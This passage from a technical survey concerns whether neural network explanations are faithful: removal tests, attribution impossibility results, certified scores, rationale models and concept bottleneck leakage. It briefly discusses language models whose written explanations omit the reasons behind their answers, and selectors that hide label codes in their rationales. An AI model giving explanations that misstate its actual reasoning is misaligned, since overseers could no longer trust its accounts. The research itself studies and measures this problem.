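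Several popular methods do badly in this test. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that removing pixels according to rankings from DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not reduce accuracy until 70% of them were gone. GradCAM and three other methods identified pixels whose removal did reduce accuracy. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found Integrated Gradients weak on this dataset, even though the method satisfies its axioms. That comparison took 120 training runs (eight methods, five shares of pixels and three repetitions), which made it infeasible on the much larger ImageNet.

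These results are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they seem. Redundant clues are a problem here, as they were in the tests of attention. If the original network used only one of two equally good clues, a new network can learn the other once the first is missing. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. Madsen and colleagues object more generally that the retrained network is not the network whose explanation is being tested. They add that retraining leaks the correct label. For instance, if the scores were computed for the correct class, the pattern of removed inputs could reveal that class.

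The test also favours blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* suggests that GradCAM beat the paper's own method because GradCAM's maps were smooth. Smoothing the other method's maps made the two perform about equally. A likely reason is that a blurry map leads the test to remove whole patches of an image, whereas a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours.

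### Training a network to accept gaps

Madsen and colleagues avoid retraining by preparing the network for masked text during fine-tuning. When they fine-tune RoBERTa for a task, they leave half of the texts in each batch intact. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the words at random. They can then test the same network that will be deployed.

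A further test checks whether masked texts are still unusual inputs for the network, by comparing its internal values on a masked text with those on randomly masked held-out texts. A mismatch can reveal a problem, but a match cannot prove that there is none. The test often found masked texts to be unusual with ordinary training, but rarely did with the new procedure, except on a few datasets at 100% masking.

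The faithfulness test itself masks the highest-scoring tenth of the words, recalculates the scores for what is left, masks the next tenth, and continues until nothing remains. Recalculating matters because a repeated clue may become important only after the first copy has gone. The result is the area between two curves, one showing performance as words disappear at random and the other as they disappear in order of importance. A score of zero means that the ranking was no better than chance. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, the smaller version of RoBERTa gave these percentages:

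| Method | Signs ignored | Signs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2 | – |
| Gradient × input | 7.1 | −3.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.7 | 31.8 |
| Leaving out one word at a time | 16.6 | 51.6 |

A search for the most damaging order of removal scored 56.4. Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods that mask words themselves are the most faithful, and they found similar results on the other datasets, 16 in all. They did not test SHAP.

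The right-hand column needs careful reading because a ranking that counts signs removes the words in favour of a class and keeps the words against it. This can push the network into the opposite answer, which lowers accuracy more than leaving it with no information. When signs are ignored, leaving out words beats the plain gradient by only 4.4 points. The search chooses the order that does best in the test, so its high score shows that the search worked, but would need support from another test to count as independent evidence of faithfulness.

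The procedure did not reduce accuracy on intact texts, but training took roughly twice as many passes over the data. On two artificial question-answering datasets, the larger RoBERTa failed to train properly in up to three out of five runs. The procedure also requires control over training, so it cannot be used to explain a network that someone else has already trained. Madsen and colleagues developed it for models that fill in masked words, not for models that write text from left to right.

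This is an unusual mixture of the two strategies. The designer constrains training, as in the structural strategy, but the constraint only ensures that the test is valid. It doesn't make any explanation true, because the network may still use the words in any way. Someone still has to propose a ranking and test it.

### A limit on what the scores can reveal

Better tests would not help if the scores lacked the information people want from them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with any complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is the local accuracy property described above. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

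The theorem concerns questions about small changes, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant. Suppose a model looks only at income, and the background is a single applicant who earns 20,000. For an applicant who earns 50,000, completeness requires income's score to be f(50,000) − f(20,000), the difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants. If those outputs are 0.7 and 0.4, the score is 0.3, whether the output rises or falls just above 50,000. If both outputs were 0.7, the score would be zero, even if the output changed steeply on either side of 50,000.

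Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same freedom exists with many features. For any score, and any way the output might change as one feature varies near the input, some model has both. Their result assumes that the background includes values of the feature outside the chosen neighbourhood of the input. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to behave in the chosen way inside the neighbourhood and be piecewise linear outside it, which ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do.

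They state the conclusion as a limit on any rule for deciding between two behaviours, say rising and falling, from the scores alone. Let specificity be the probability that the rule answers "rising" for a rising model, and sensitivity the probability that it answers "falling" for a falling one, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches this limit without looking at the model, since both probabilities are 0.5.

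This is a worst-case result, so the methods may still do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

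The theorem also does not apply where the user knows more about the model. If the model is linear, for instance, SHAP recovers its behaviour exactly. The theorem does not cover questions about average outputs over a background either, and SHAP scores describe these averages correctly. The mistake is to read a score as a prediction about the individual input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the outcome, and the theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general.

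Their alternative is to test the network directly, by changing the feature many times and looking at the output. For a watermark of ten pixels on an X-ray, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes that the limit on how fast the output can change is known, and that the user cares about output changes above 1% when the pixels change by 5%. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for searching a whole image.

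*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Equally good models can use these features differently, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next, just as attention weights may differ between training runs.

### Guarantees for values and for stability

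Some importance scores have had mathematical guarantees since at least 2019, when Levine, Singla and Feizi proved a limit on how much small changes to an image could alter the set of highest-scoring pixels.

Exact SHAP scores take a lot of computation because n features form 2ⁿ sets. With 60 features there are more than 10¹⁸ sets, so most programs estimate the scores from a sample. Boetius and colleagues calculate guaranteed limits instead. Their program starts with all the sets in one group and uses the bounding technique from neural network verifiers to find the smallest and largest contribution that the feature could make to any set in the group. Multiplying these by the group's total weight gives a lower and an upper limit on the score. The program then splits the group into sets that contain some other feature and sets that do not, and bounds each half separately. With repeated splitting,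 the limits close in on the exact score, and they meet at the latest when every group holds a single set.

The standard program, which tries every set of features, took 9 seconds with 20 features and ran out of memory with 22. Verified SHAP took 20 seconds with 20 features, but it could find exact scores for up to 25, which took just over five minutes. For one dataset with 60 features, it narrowed every score to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but could not reach 1% within the ten-minute limit. On three other datasets it found no useful limits on the scores. The networks in this comparison were small, with at most three hidden layers of 64 neurons. For an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches, Verified SHAP found the exact scores in 34 seconds, because many of the sets gave the same output.

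This certifies the computed value, which removes estimation error and gives researchers correct answers to compare faster programs against. It does not change what the value means, and Boetius and colleagues say that they are not defending SHAP's axioms. For AND and OR with the all-zero background, an exact calculation still gives every feature a score of 1/2. A different background gives different scores that are also exact.

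Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify which pixels in a saliency map will keep their category if someone alters the image slightly. They divide the map into two categories, the top K% of pixels and the rest, and recalculate it for 100 copies of the image with random noise added. They certify a pixel if it falls in the same category with a probability above 75%, and otherwise leave it undecided. The certificate guarantees with 99.9% confidence that the pixel keeps its category in the smoothed map for every change to the image up to a certain size.

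That size is the noise level times a constant that depends on the 75% threshold, here 0.15 × 0.67 ≈ 0.10. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the underlying result for classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They explain that a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255, the full range from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. On that scale, 0.10 would allow one pixel to change by about 25. The guarantee needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works with large networks. Anani and colleagues applied it to 12 methods and five ImageNet classifiers.

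Anani and colleagues found that stable importance maps can fail to highlight the right part of an image. They joined four photographs of different classes into a square and counted how many of the pixels certified as important for one class lay in that class's photograph. When they calculated plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation at the last layer of one classifier, the maps were among the most stable but located the right photograph no better than chance. The maps were nearly constant grid patterns, which noise hardly changed. Removing the highlighted pixels still caused a steep fall in the classifier's confidence. The researchers suspect that the grid of holes disrupted the prediction without removing the relevant evidence, a confound that also affects removal tests without certificates.

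## Classifiers that see only the text they cite as their reason

Removal tests are meant to check, after training, whether a network relies on the words that an explanation highlights. A select-then-predict model is instead built so that its classifier receives only those words. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and picks out a few words, called the rationale. A second network, the predictor, classifies the text from the rationale alone.

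Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a model to predict how reviewers had rated aspects of a beer, such as its look and smell. Let zₜ be 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 if it does not. For a review with true rating y and predicted rating ŷ, a selection costs

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The squared error keeps the prediction accurate. The sum after λ₁ counts the selected words, and the sum after λ₂ counts the switches between selected and unselected words. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a review make two switches, while three scattered words make six, so training favours short phrases. The training data contain ratings but no rationales.

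The selector assigns a probability to every possible selection, and training should minimise the average loss over all of them. The reviews average 145 words, and a review of that length has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, more than 10⁴³, which is too many to evaluate. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few selections at random and adjust the selector to make those with lower loss more likely. The estimates this gives are noisy, and the result can depend heavily on chance. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained a version of the model on film-review sentences from five random starting points, and its F1 score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

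When training succeeds, the rationales are on topic, which makes them plausible. For ratings of a beer's appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model.

### Training the parts one after the other

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* brought together Jain and Wallace with Wiegreffe and Pinter, who had disagreed with them about attention a year earlier. Their method, FRESH, replaces joint training with three separate steps. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use its gradients or attention weights to score each word. Next they keep only the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken stretch. Finally they train a new classifier on the shortened texts alone. The guarantee holds even if the scores misrepresent the first classifier, because they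 only determine what the new classifier can read.

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on film-review sentences (SST), news articles (AG News), abstracts of clinical trials (Evidence Inference), full film reviews (Movies) and questions about a passage (MultiRC). The table gives F1 scores, using the best variant of each method:

| | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
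| Share of text kept | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Classifier on full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Joint training (Lei and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| FRESH | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The comparison slightly favours FRESH because it had four variants to choose from and joint training had two. FRESH's largest loss was on SST, where sentences average 17 words, so the predictor received only three or four.

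The researchers also asked people to classify 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC answers from the rationales alone. People classified 92% of the film reviews correctly from unbroken stretches chosen by FRESH, 99% from rationales marked by humans, and 84% from random stretches. They rated the FRESH and human rationales about equally readable, at 3.88 and 3.82 out of 5. On MultiRC, they scored 69% with FRESH, 87% with human rationales and 65% with random stretches, so FRESH was only slightly better than random selection at finding passages that people could use.

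### What the constraint guarantees

The predictor receives only the selected words, so changing the other words cannot alter the prediction if the selection stays the same. This holds for every text and needs no test. However, the selector reads the whole text, so changing an unselected word can change the selection and therefore the prediction.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) overlooks this when it describes unselected input as guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction. Jain and colleagues are more careful, claiming to know which part of the text informed the classification but not why the selector chose it or how the predictor used it.

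Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate the gap with an invented film review. The reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. If "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and the selector has learned to imitate the rationales people give, which avoid citing a country as a reason, then the selector could choose "negative" because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would then reverse the prediction, although the predictor would receive neither word.

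### Punctuation as a code

A rationale can also be uninformative. Suppose every review contains a comma and a full stop, and the selector can classify reviews as positive or negative from the full text with 95% accuracy. It gives the predictor only a comma when it classifies a review as positive, and only a full stop when it classifies one as negative. Once the predictor has learned which mark goes with which class, it is also right 95% of the time, and the stated reason for every positive verdict is ",". The guarantee still holds because the predictor received only the cited text, but the explanation leaves out how the selector made the decision.

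This is leakage, and the cost function of Lei and colleagues encourages it. Selecting a single comma in the middle of a text adds λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the cost, while selecting an informative seven-word phrase adds 7λ₁ + 2λ₂. If both lead to the same prediction, the comma gives a lower cost. Concept bottleneck models, which predict from human-named concepts, can leak similarly through their concept values.

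Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that such codes are optimal under fairly general conditions: the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and joint training penalises larger selections. The best selector then picks at most one feature per input. They demonstrate the problem with L2X, an existing method that trains selector and predictor together, which classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel of each image. One pixel reveals little about a digit's shape, but its position can encode the label, since ten digits need only ten different positions.

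Jethani and colleagues exposed the code by giving the selected pixels to a separate network. They had trained this network on random selections, so it could not have learned the code. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, which is about chance. Some of the fall may have occurred because the network had usually seen around half of each image in training and was not used to nearly blank pictures. Even so, the brightness of one pixel could hardly be enough to identify ten digits 96% of the time. A ROAR test would have missed the problem, because the network it retrains can also learn the code.

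Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections and trains the selector to find features that this predictor can use. The selector then gains nothing by using a code, because the predictor never learns it. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy, and 86.7% when the separate network classified them. That check suits REAL-X particularly well, because the separate network is trained in the same way as the REAL-X predictor.

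Random selections also help prevent rationales that contain real evidence but omit the deciding feature. Suppose a blood test for heart damage determines which of two scans best predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. The selector can read the blood test and pass on only the appropriate scan, and the predictor can infer the test result from which scan arrives. The blood test then influences every prediction without appearing in any rationale. On three artificial datasets with a deciding feature of this kind, REAL-X always selected it, while L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs.

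Training FRESH does not reward inventing a code, because the selections are final before the predictor starts training. The selections may still carry hidden information, since the scores come from a classifier that has learned the labels. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for one that conveys information in a way its reader would not expect. They tested for this by training another network to guess a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On AG News, which has four classes, it guessed correctly 35% of the time for FRESH and 41% for the model of Lei and colleagues, compared with 25% for random guessing. The positions therefore contain some information about the decision, but as Jacovi and Goldberg say, this does not prove that the predictor uses it. The most telling words might appear in different places in news stories on different topics.

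### An adversary that reads the leftovers

If the rationale is only a comma, all the real evidence remains in the unselected text. To discourage this failure, which they call degeneration, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, added a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and they penalised the selector when that network succeeded. They also proved that the combined training loss is minimised by a selection that is sufficient, compact and leaves too little evidence behind to predict the label. The proof assumes that such a selection exists and that the predictors are powerful enough, and it does not guarantee that training will find such a selection.

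The clearest evidence for the adversary comes from a selector that first classifies the full text and then uses that answer to choose words. On reviews of a beer's appearance, the predictor was 87.0% accurate with the selector's rationales, almost the same as a classifier on the full text. But a network trained on the words the selector left out was 85.8% accurate, so the rationales omitted most of the evidence. Adding the adversary lowered that network's accuracy to 73.6% and the predictor's to 85.3%. A classifier given no words was 51.3% accurate, so a good deal of evidence still lay outside the rationales.

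The same paper offers a less convincing example of degeneration in ordinary training. The model of Lei and colleagues selected colour words, such as "yellow", and Yu and colleagues suspected that it used some colours to signal a good rating and others a bad one. But a beer's colour may affect how people rate its appearance. The adversary cannot show which explanation is right, because it penalises any evidence left in the unselected text, including a second clue that the model never used.

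### When both networks get stuck

The two networks can settle on a poor rationale without using a code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* gives the example of a text with two sentences, where the first is more informative. The loss is 1 if both networks concentrate on the first sentence, 2 if both concentrate on the second, and 10 or 20 if they concentrate on different sentences. If both start on the second sentence, they will stay there, because neither can reduce its loss by switching alone.

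The shape of the training loss explains why this happens. Let p be the probability of selecting the first sentence, and let L₁ and L₂ be a given predictor's losses on the two sentences. The predictor's average loss is pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂, which is a straight line in p. If the predictor always adapts to the selector, the loss at each p is the lowest of many such lines. The lower edge of a set of straight lines can bend only downwards, so its minima lie at the ends, where the selector always picks the same sentence, and training can settle at the end where that sentence is the wrong one.

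To induce this, the researchers added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review, and the choice of mark matched the label 80% of the time. The task was to predict the rating for aroma, which the first sentence rarely discusses. The ordinary model picked the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews and was still 83.3% accurate. Unlike in the invented example, the punctuation was a real clue in the data, so a rationale that included it could be faithful but unhelpful.

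To fix this, they train the selector through an additional predictor that sees every sentence, weighted by attention, and penalise disagreement between the two predictors. They discard the extra predictor after training. The selector then picked the first sentence in 29.8% of the same reviews. Training the parts separately, as FRESH does, also breaks the cycle, because the selector no longer adapts to the predictor.

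### A guarantee from two opposing selectors

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) based a theorem on the idea of an adversary. A classifier called Arthur receives part of an input from one of two selectors, without knowing which. Merlin chooses features to lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana chooses features to lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur can also answer "don't know".

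In the punctuation example, Arthur would take a comma to mean "positive". Morgana could then send a comma from a negative review, and Arthur would classify it wrongly. To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to punctuation, so Merlin has to find words that are rare in the other class.

The theorem concerns precision. Take an input at random and look at the feature that Merlin selects from it. Precision is the probability that another random input containing this feature belongs to the same class, averaged over Merlin's selections. Let c be the rate at which Arthur fails to give the correct class from Merlin's features, and s the rate at which Morgana gets a wrong class out of Arthur, both measured on the class where the rate is higher. If the two classes are equally common, then

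precision ≥ 1 − c − ks / (1 − c + ks)

where k = κ/α. The number α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's at finding the features that persuade Arthur, and κ measures an awkward kind of correlation in the data.

Wäldchen and colleagues explain κ with pictures of fish and fruit. In one class, six pictures show a single fruit each and a seventh shows six fish. In the other, six pictures show a single fish each and a seventh shows all six fruits. Merlin can send a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, which works for six of the seven pictures in each class. Yet each fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is 0.5. Morgana can exploit this only in the two pictures that show six objects. In this example κ is 6. The adversary of Yu and colleagues has the same limitation.

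The guarantee depends heavily on k. If c and s are both 5%, the bound is 0.90 for k = 1 and 0.71 for k = 6. For k = 20 it is 0.44, which is not useful because an uninformative feature already has a precision of 0.5. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and 1/α are modest, and they acknowledge that nobody can currently confirm a small κ for a real dataset. In general, κ cannot exceed the number of possible features in an input, but this number grows exponentially if any set of pixels counts as a feature. The theorem also requires exactly two classes and one correct class per input.

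On pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision never fell below the bound the researchers calculated by ignoring κ and α. This supports the assumption for those images, though the bound was loose for small selections. A second theorem avoids both numbers by letting Morgana search exhaustively. It guarantees perfect precision on a subset of the data, and this subset includes nearly all the data if Arthur rarely fails. Such a search is feasible for small tables, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven columns from 14.

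In an experiment with census data, researchers trained a classifier, Arthur, to accept only men. Merlin could send Arthur one feature at a time and was penalised for sending "sex". In training without Morgana, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur went on discriminating. When Arthur also had to withstand Morgana, Merlin sent "sex" again despite the same penalty, which exposed the bias. A stronger penalty stopped Merlin from sending "sex", but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped too. The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the data because Merlin could have used them as legitimate-looking substitutes for sex.

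Under its assumptions, the theorem therefore rules out arbitrary codes by guaranteeing that a feature is informative about the class, but it does not describe how Merlin chooses features. In the Iran example, "disappointed" could be highly informative without being the word that determined the selector's choice.

### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose the predict-select-verify method, in which the predictor classifies the full text before a selector looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same class on their own. The final step checks that the selected words do so. Because the decision has already been made, the selector cannot control it by encoding a class in its choice of words, and the method does not reduce accuracy.

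It also gives up the guarantee of select-then-predict models, because the predictor has read the whole text. A verified rationale shows that certain words are enough for the prediction, but the predictor may have relied on others. The check can also be too easy to pass. A two-class predictor must assign even an empty text to one of the classes, so an empty rationale would pass for every text it assigns to that class. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that many rationales can pass, but they also require the words to explain why the model chose one class rather than another.

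In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) built a similar check into training. Their network reads the full input and produces both a prediction and a set of features that should be sufficient for it. During training, the network then processes the input again with those features unchanged and the others altered. The loss has three terms, which penalize wrong predictions, predictions that change on the second pass, and large feature sets. Training can alter the other features by replacing them with a fixed value, drawing them at random, or searching for the most damaging values within a given range.

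The alternative is to search for a small sufficient set after training. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest one is NP-complete even for a single fixed replacement value, and harder still for a range of values, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. On ImageNet photographs, a search method called Anchors took about two minutes per image, while the trained network produced its set almost instantly.

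Bassan and colleagues tested whether these sets are sufficient but did not prove that they are. They attacked each prediction by altering every pixel outside the set by at most 0.12. The prediction held for 99.3% of handwritten digits, 90.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 80.9% of ImageNet images. The sets for the other images were not sufficient, and a stronger attack might have found more failures. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell by 4.7 percentage points.

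For the digits, the sets averaged 1.4% of the image, or about 11 pixels, but those pixels may not have decided the answer. A network that resists all small changes would keep its prediction with no pixels fixed, and this training method encourages such resistance. Replacing the other features with a fixed value raises a different problem. The pattern of replacements is visible on the second pass, so it could serve as a code, like the comma, and the losses do not prevent this.

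Self-explaining graph networks have a related problem. They classify a graph, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds, and present part of it as the reason. In a formal analysis at ICML 2025, Azzolin and colleagues showed that the smallest part that gets the same prediction is also a logically sufficient reason for some tasks, but that in general it can be less informative than such a reason. Suppose a network answers "yes" only if every node in a graph is red. A single red node also gets a "yes", so it qualifies as a smallest explanation, even though recolouring any other node in the full graph would change the answer.

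### Explanations that language models write

A language model that explains its answer in sentences can still base the answer on reasons it leaves out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, such explanations help other models predict what the first model will do. But about 15% of explanations from two small models, and about 7% from frontier models, led every predicting model to the wrong answer. The share of unfaithful explanations could be higher, since explanations that misled only some of the predictors were not counted. Some of the failures may not be due to unfaithfulness, because no explanation can make an inconsistent model fully predictable.

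Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to tie written explanations to facts that a program can check. They inserted checkable claims into the model's reasoning and trained an extra component to predict the checker's results from the model's internal states as the model processed the explanation. In a programming task, the component's predictions matched the checker's results 98.6% of the time. The inserted claims were correct, but the fluent prose around them described unrelated algorithms.

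## Concept bottleneck models

A select-then-predict model limits its classifier to a few words of the input. A concept bottleneck model limits it to a list of named properties. To identify a bird, one network, the concept encoder g, takes a photograph x and gives a value to each concept, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak". A second network, the label predictor f, computes the species ŷ from those values alone:

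ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The designer chooses the concepts before training, and each training image needs a label for every concept as well as for the species. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concept values ĉ.

Researchers had built such models by 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design and compared three ways to train it. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. Sequential training also starts with g, but f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise

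label loss + λ × concept loss

A small λ lets the encoder get the concepts slightly wrong if this improves the label.

A user can correct a concept and watch the prediction change. Suppose a model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays gives "bone spur" a high value, but a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. The radiologist sets the value to zero and reruns only f. If the predicted grade falls, the original grade depended on the "bone spur" value.

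### Accuracy and corrections in the first experiments

Koh and colleagues used two datasets. The first has about 36,000 knee x-rays, with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The second has about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. The table gives the typical error in the grade (the root mean square error) and the share of birds misidentified.

| Training | Arthritis grade | Bird species |
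|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions on the x-rays less accurate. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two training methods.

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate, as one would expect, because its label predictor had been trained on true concept values. But when they trained a joint x-ray model with λ set to only 0.01, giving it the true concepts made its predictions slightly worse.

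### The half that the constraint covers

The architecture guarantees that any two images with the same concept values get the same label, so no test is needed. How much a user learns from this guarantee depends on f. For the birds, f was a single linear layer, so anyone can see how much each concept adds to each species' score. For the x-rays, f was a three-layer network, which is itself hard to interpret.

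The constraint does not cover the encoder, an ordinary deep network that may infer "black wings" from anything that correlates with black wings in the training data. Koh and colleagues replaced the noisy bird labels with a majority vote within each species, so every training bird of a given species had the same 112 labels. An encoder could therefore recognise the species first and then report that species' attributes. Its concept values would be accurate, but the explanation would wrongly imply that the model identified the species from those attributes.

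Another of their experiments suggests that the encoders did use more than the bird. They pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and switched the backgrounds for testing. The concept models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, against 63% for the ordinary network, so the concepts gave some protection. But about 7% of the concept values were wrong, compared with about 3% on the original photographs, even though changing the background does not change features such as the shape of a beak. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps of the encoders to look for the same problem, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, takes the maps to show that accurate concept predictors need not rely only on features of the concept. The switched backgrounds are better evidence, because the maps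 came from Integrated Gradients, whose faithfulness is doubtful.

### Reading the species from 0.91 and 0.93

Even when every concept is correct, its exact value can carry something else. Take two species, A and B, that share all the listed concepts. The encoder reports "has wings" as 0.91 for A and 0.93 for B, and the label predictor computes

score for B = 500 × (value − 0.92)

This gives scores of −5 for species A and +5 for species B, or probabilities of B of 0.7% and 99.3%. A user correctly sees that both birds almost certainly have wings, but cannot tell that the label depends on the second decimal place. This is leakage, and the decimal place works as a code, like the comma a selector can use. If the user sets the value to 1 to confirm that a bird of species A has wings, the score rises to 40 and the model's correct prediction becomes wrong.

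Joint training favors this arrangement. With the usual logarithmic losses, reporting 0.91 and 0.93 instead of 0.99 for both raises the average concept loss by about 0.07. Telling the species apart lowers the label loss from 0.69, the loss for a coin toss, to 0.01. With λ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues chose for the birds, the code adds 0.0007 to the weighted concept loss and takes about 0.68 off the label loss. Raising λ increases the penalty on the code, but the encoder can then use 0.989 and 0.991 while the label predictor multiplies the difference by 5,000, which brings the extra concept loss close to zero.

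Independent training removes the incentive to encode extra label information in the concept predictions, because the encoder is trained without species labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested this on models with a single concept each. The jointly trained models predicted the label more accurately than the true concept value alone would allow, while the independently and sequentially trained models were about as accurate as predictions made from the true value.

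### Measures of leakage

Concept accuracy does not reveal the problem, because 0.91 and 0.93 both count as a correct "yes". Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and one with λ at 0.01. Both got essentially every concept and every label right. They then gave each model the true concepts. The model with λ at 0.1 was as accurate as a label predictor trained on true concepts, but the model with λ at 0.01 was 67 percentage points less accurate. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that corrections had no useful effect on a standard concept bottleneck model, even though the model had high accuracy.

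If correct concepts make a model of this kind worse, it was relying on something else. But a model can respond well to corrections and still leak, so Parisini and colleagues define two scores that look for the extra information directly. For concept i, the concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)

or zero if this is negative. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, and I is the part of it that a concept value removes, first for the predicted value ĉᵢ and then for the true value cᵢ. In the example, the true value of "has wings" is always 1 and says nothing about the species, while the predicted value settles it, so the score is 1, the maximum. A second score, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

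Across eight dataset settings, the first score's correlation with the loss of accuracy under correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation for an older score, which measures only information about other concepts, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The new scores are evidently better, although this comparison relies on the correction test, which Parisini and colleagues themselves say misses some leakage.

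*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both scores for four designs, using one training run of each:

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM has the best score, near zero, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low score is a good sign only if the concepts determine the label. The figures are also averages, so they can hide a severe leak in one concept. If "has wings" revealed the species completely and 111 other concepts leaked nothing, the average would be 0.009. And because the first score examines one concept at a time, it can miss information about the label that two concepts reveal only in combination.

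Other measures avoid some of these gaps. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, then compares how well they predict the labels as more concepts are included. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts is more accurate, those concepts contain information that the true ones lack. This can detect information encoded across several concepts, if the simple classifier can decode it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested an information-based measure mainly on synthetic data, where the researchers control the amount of leakage.

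### What the remedies cost

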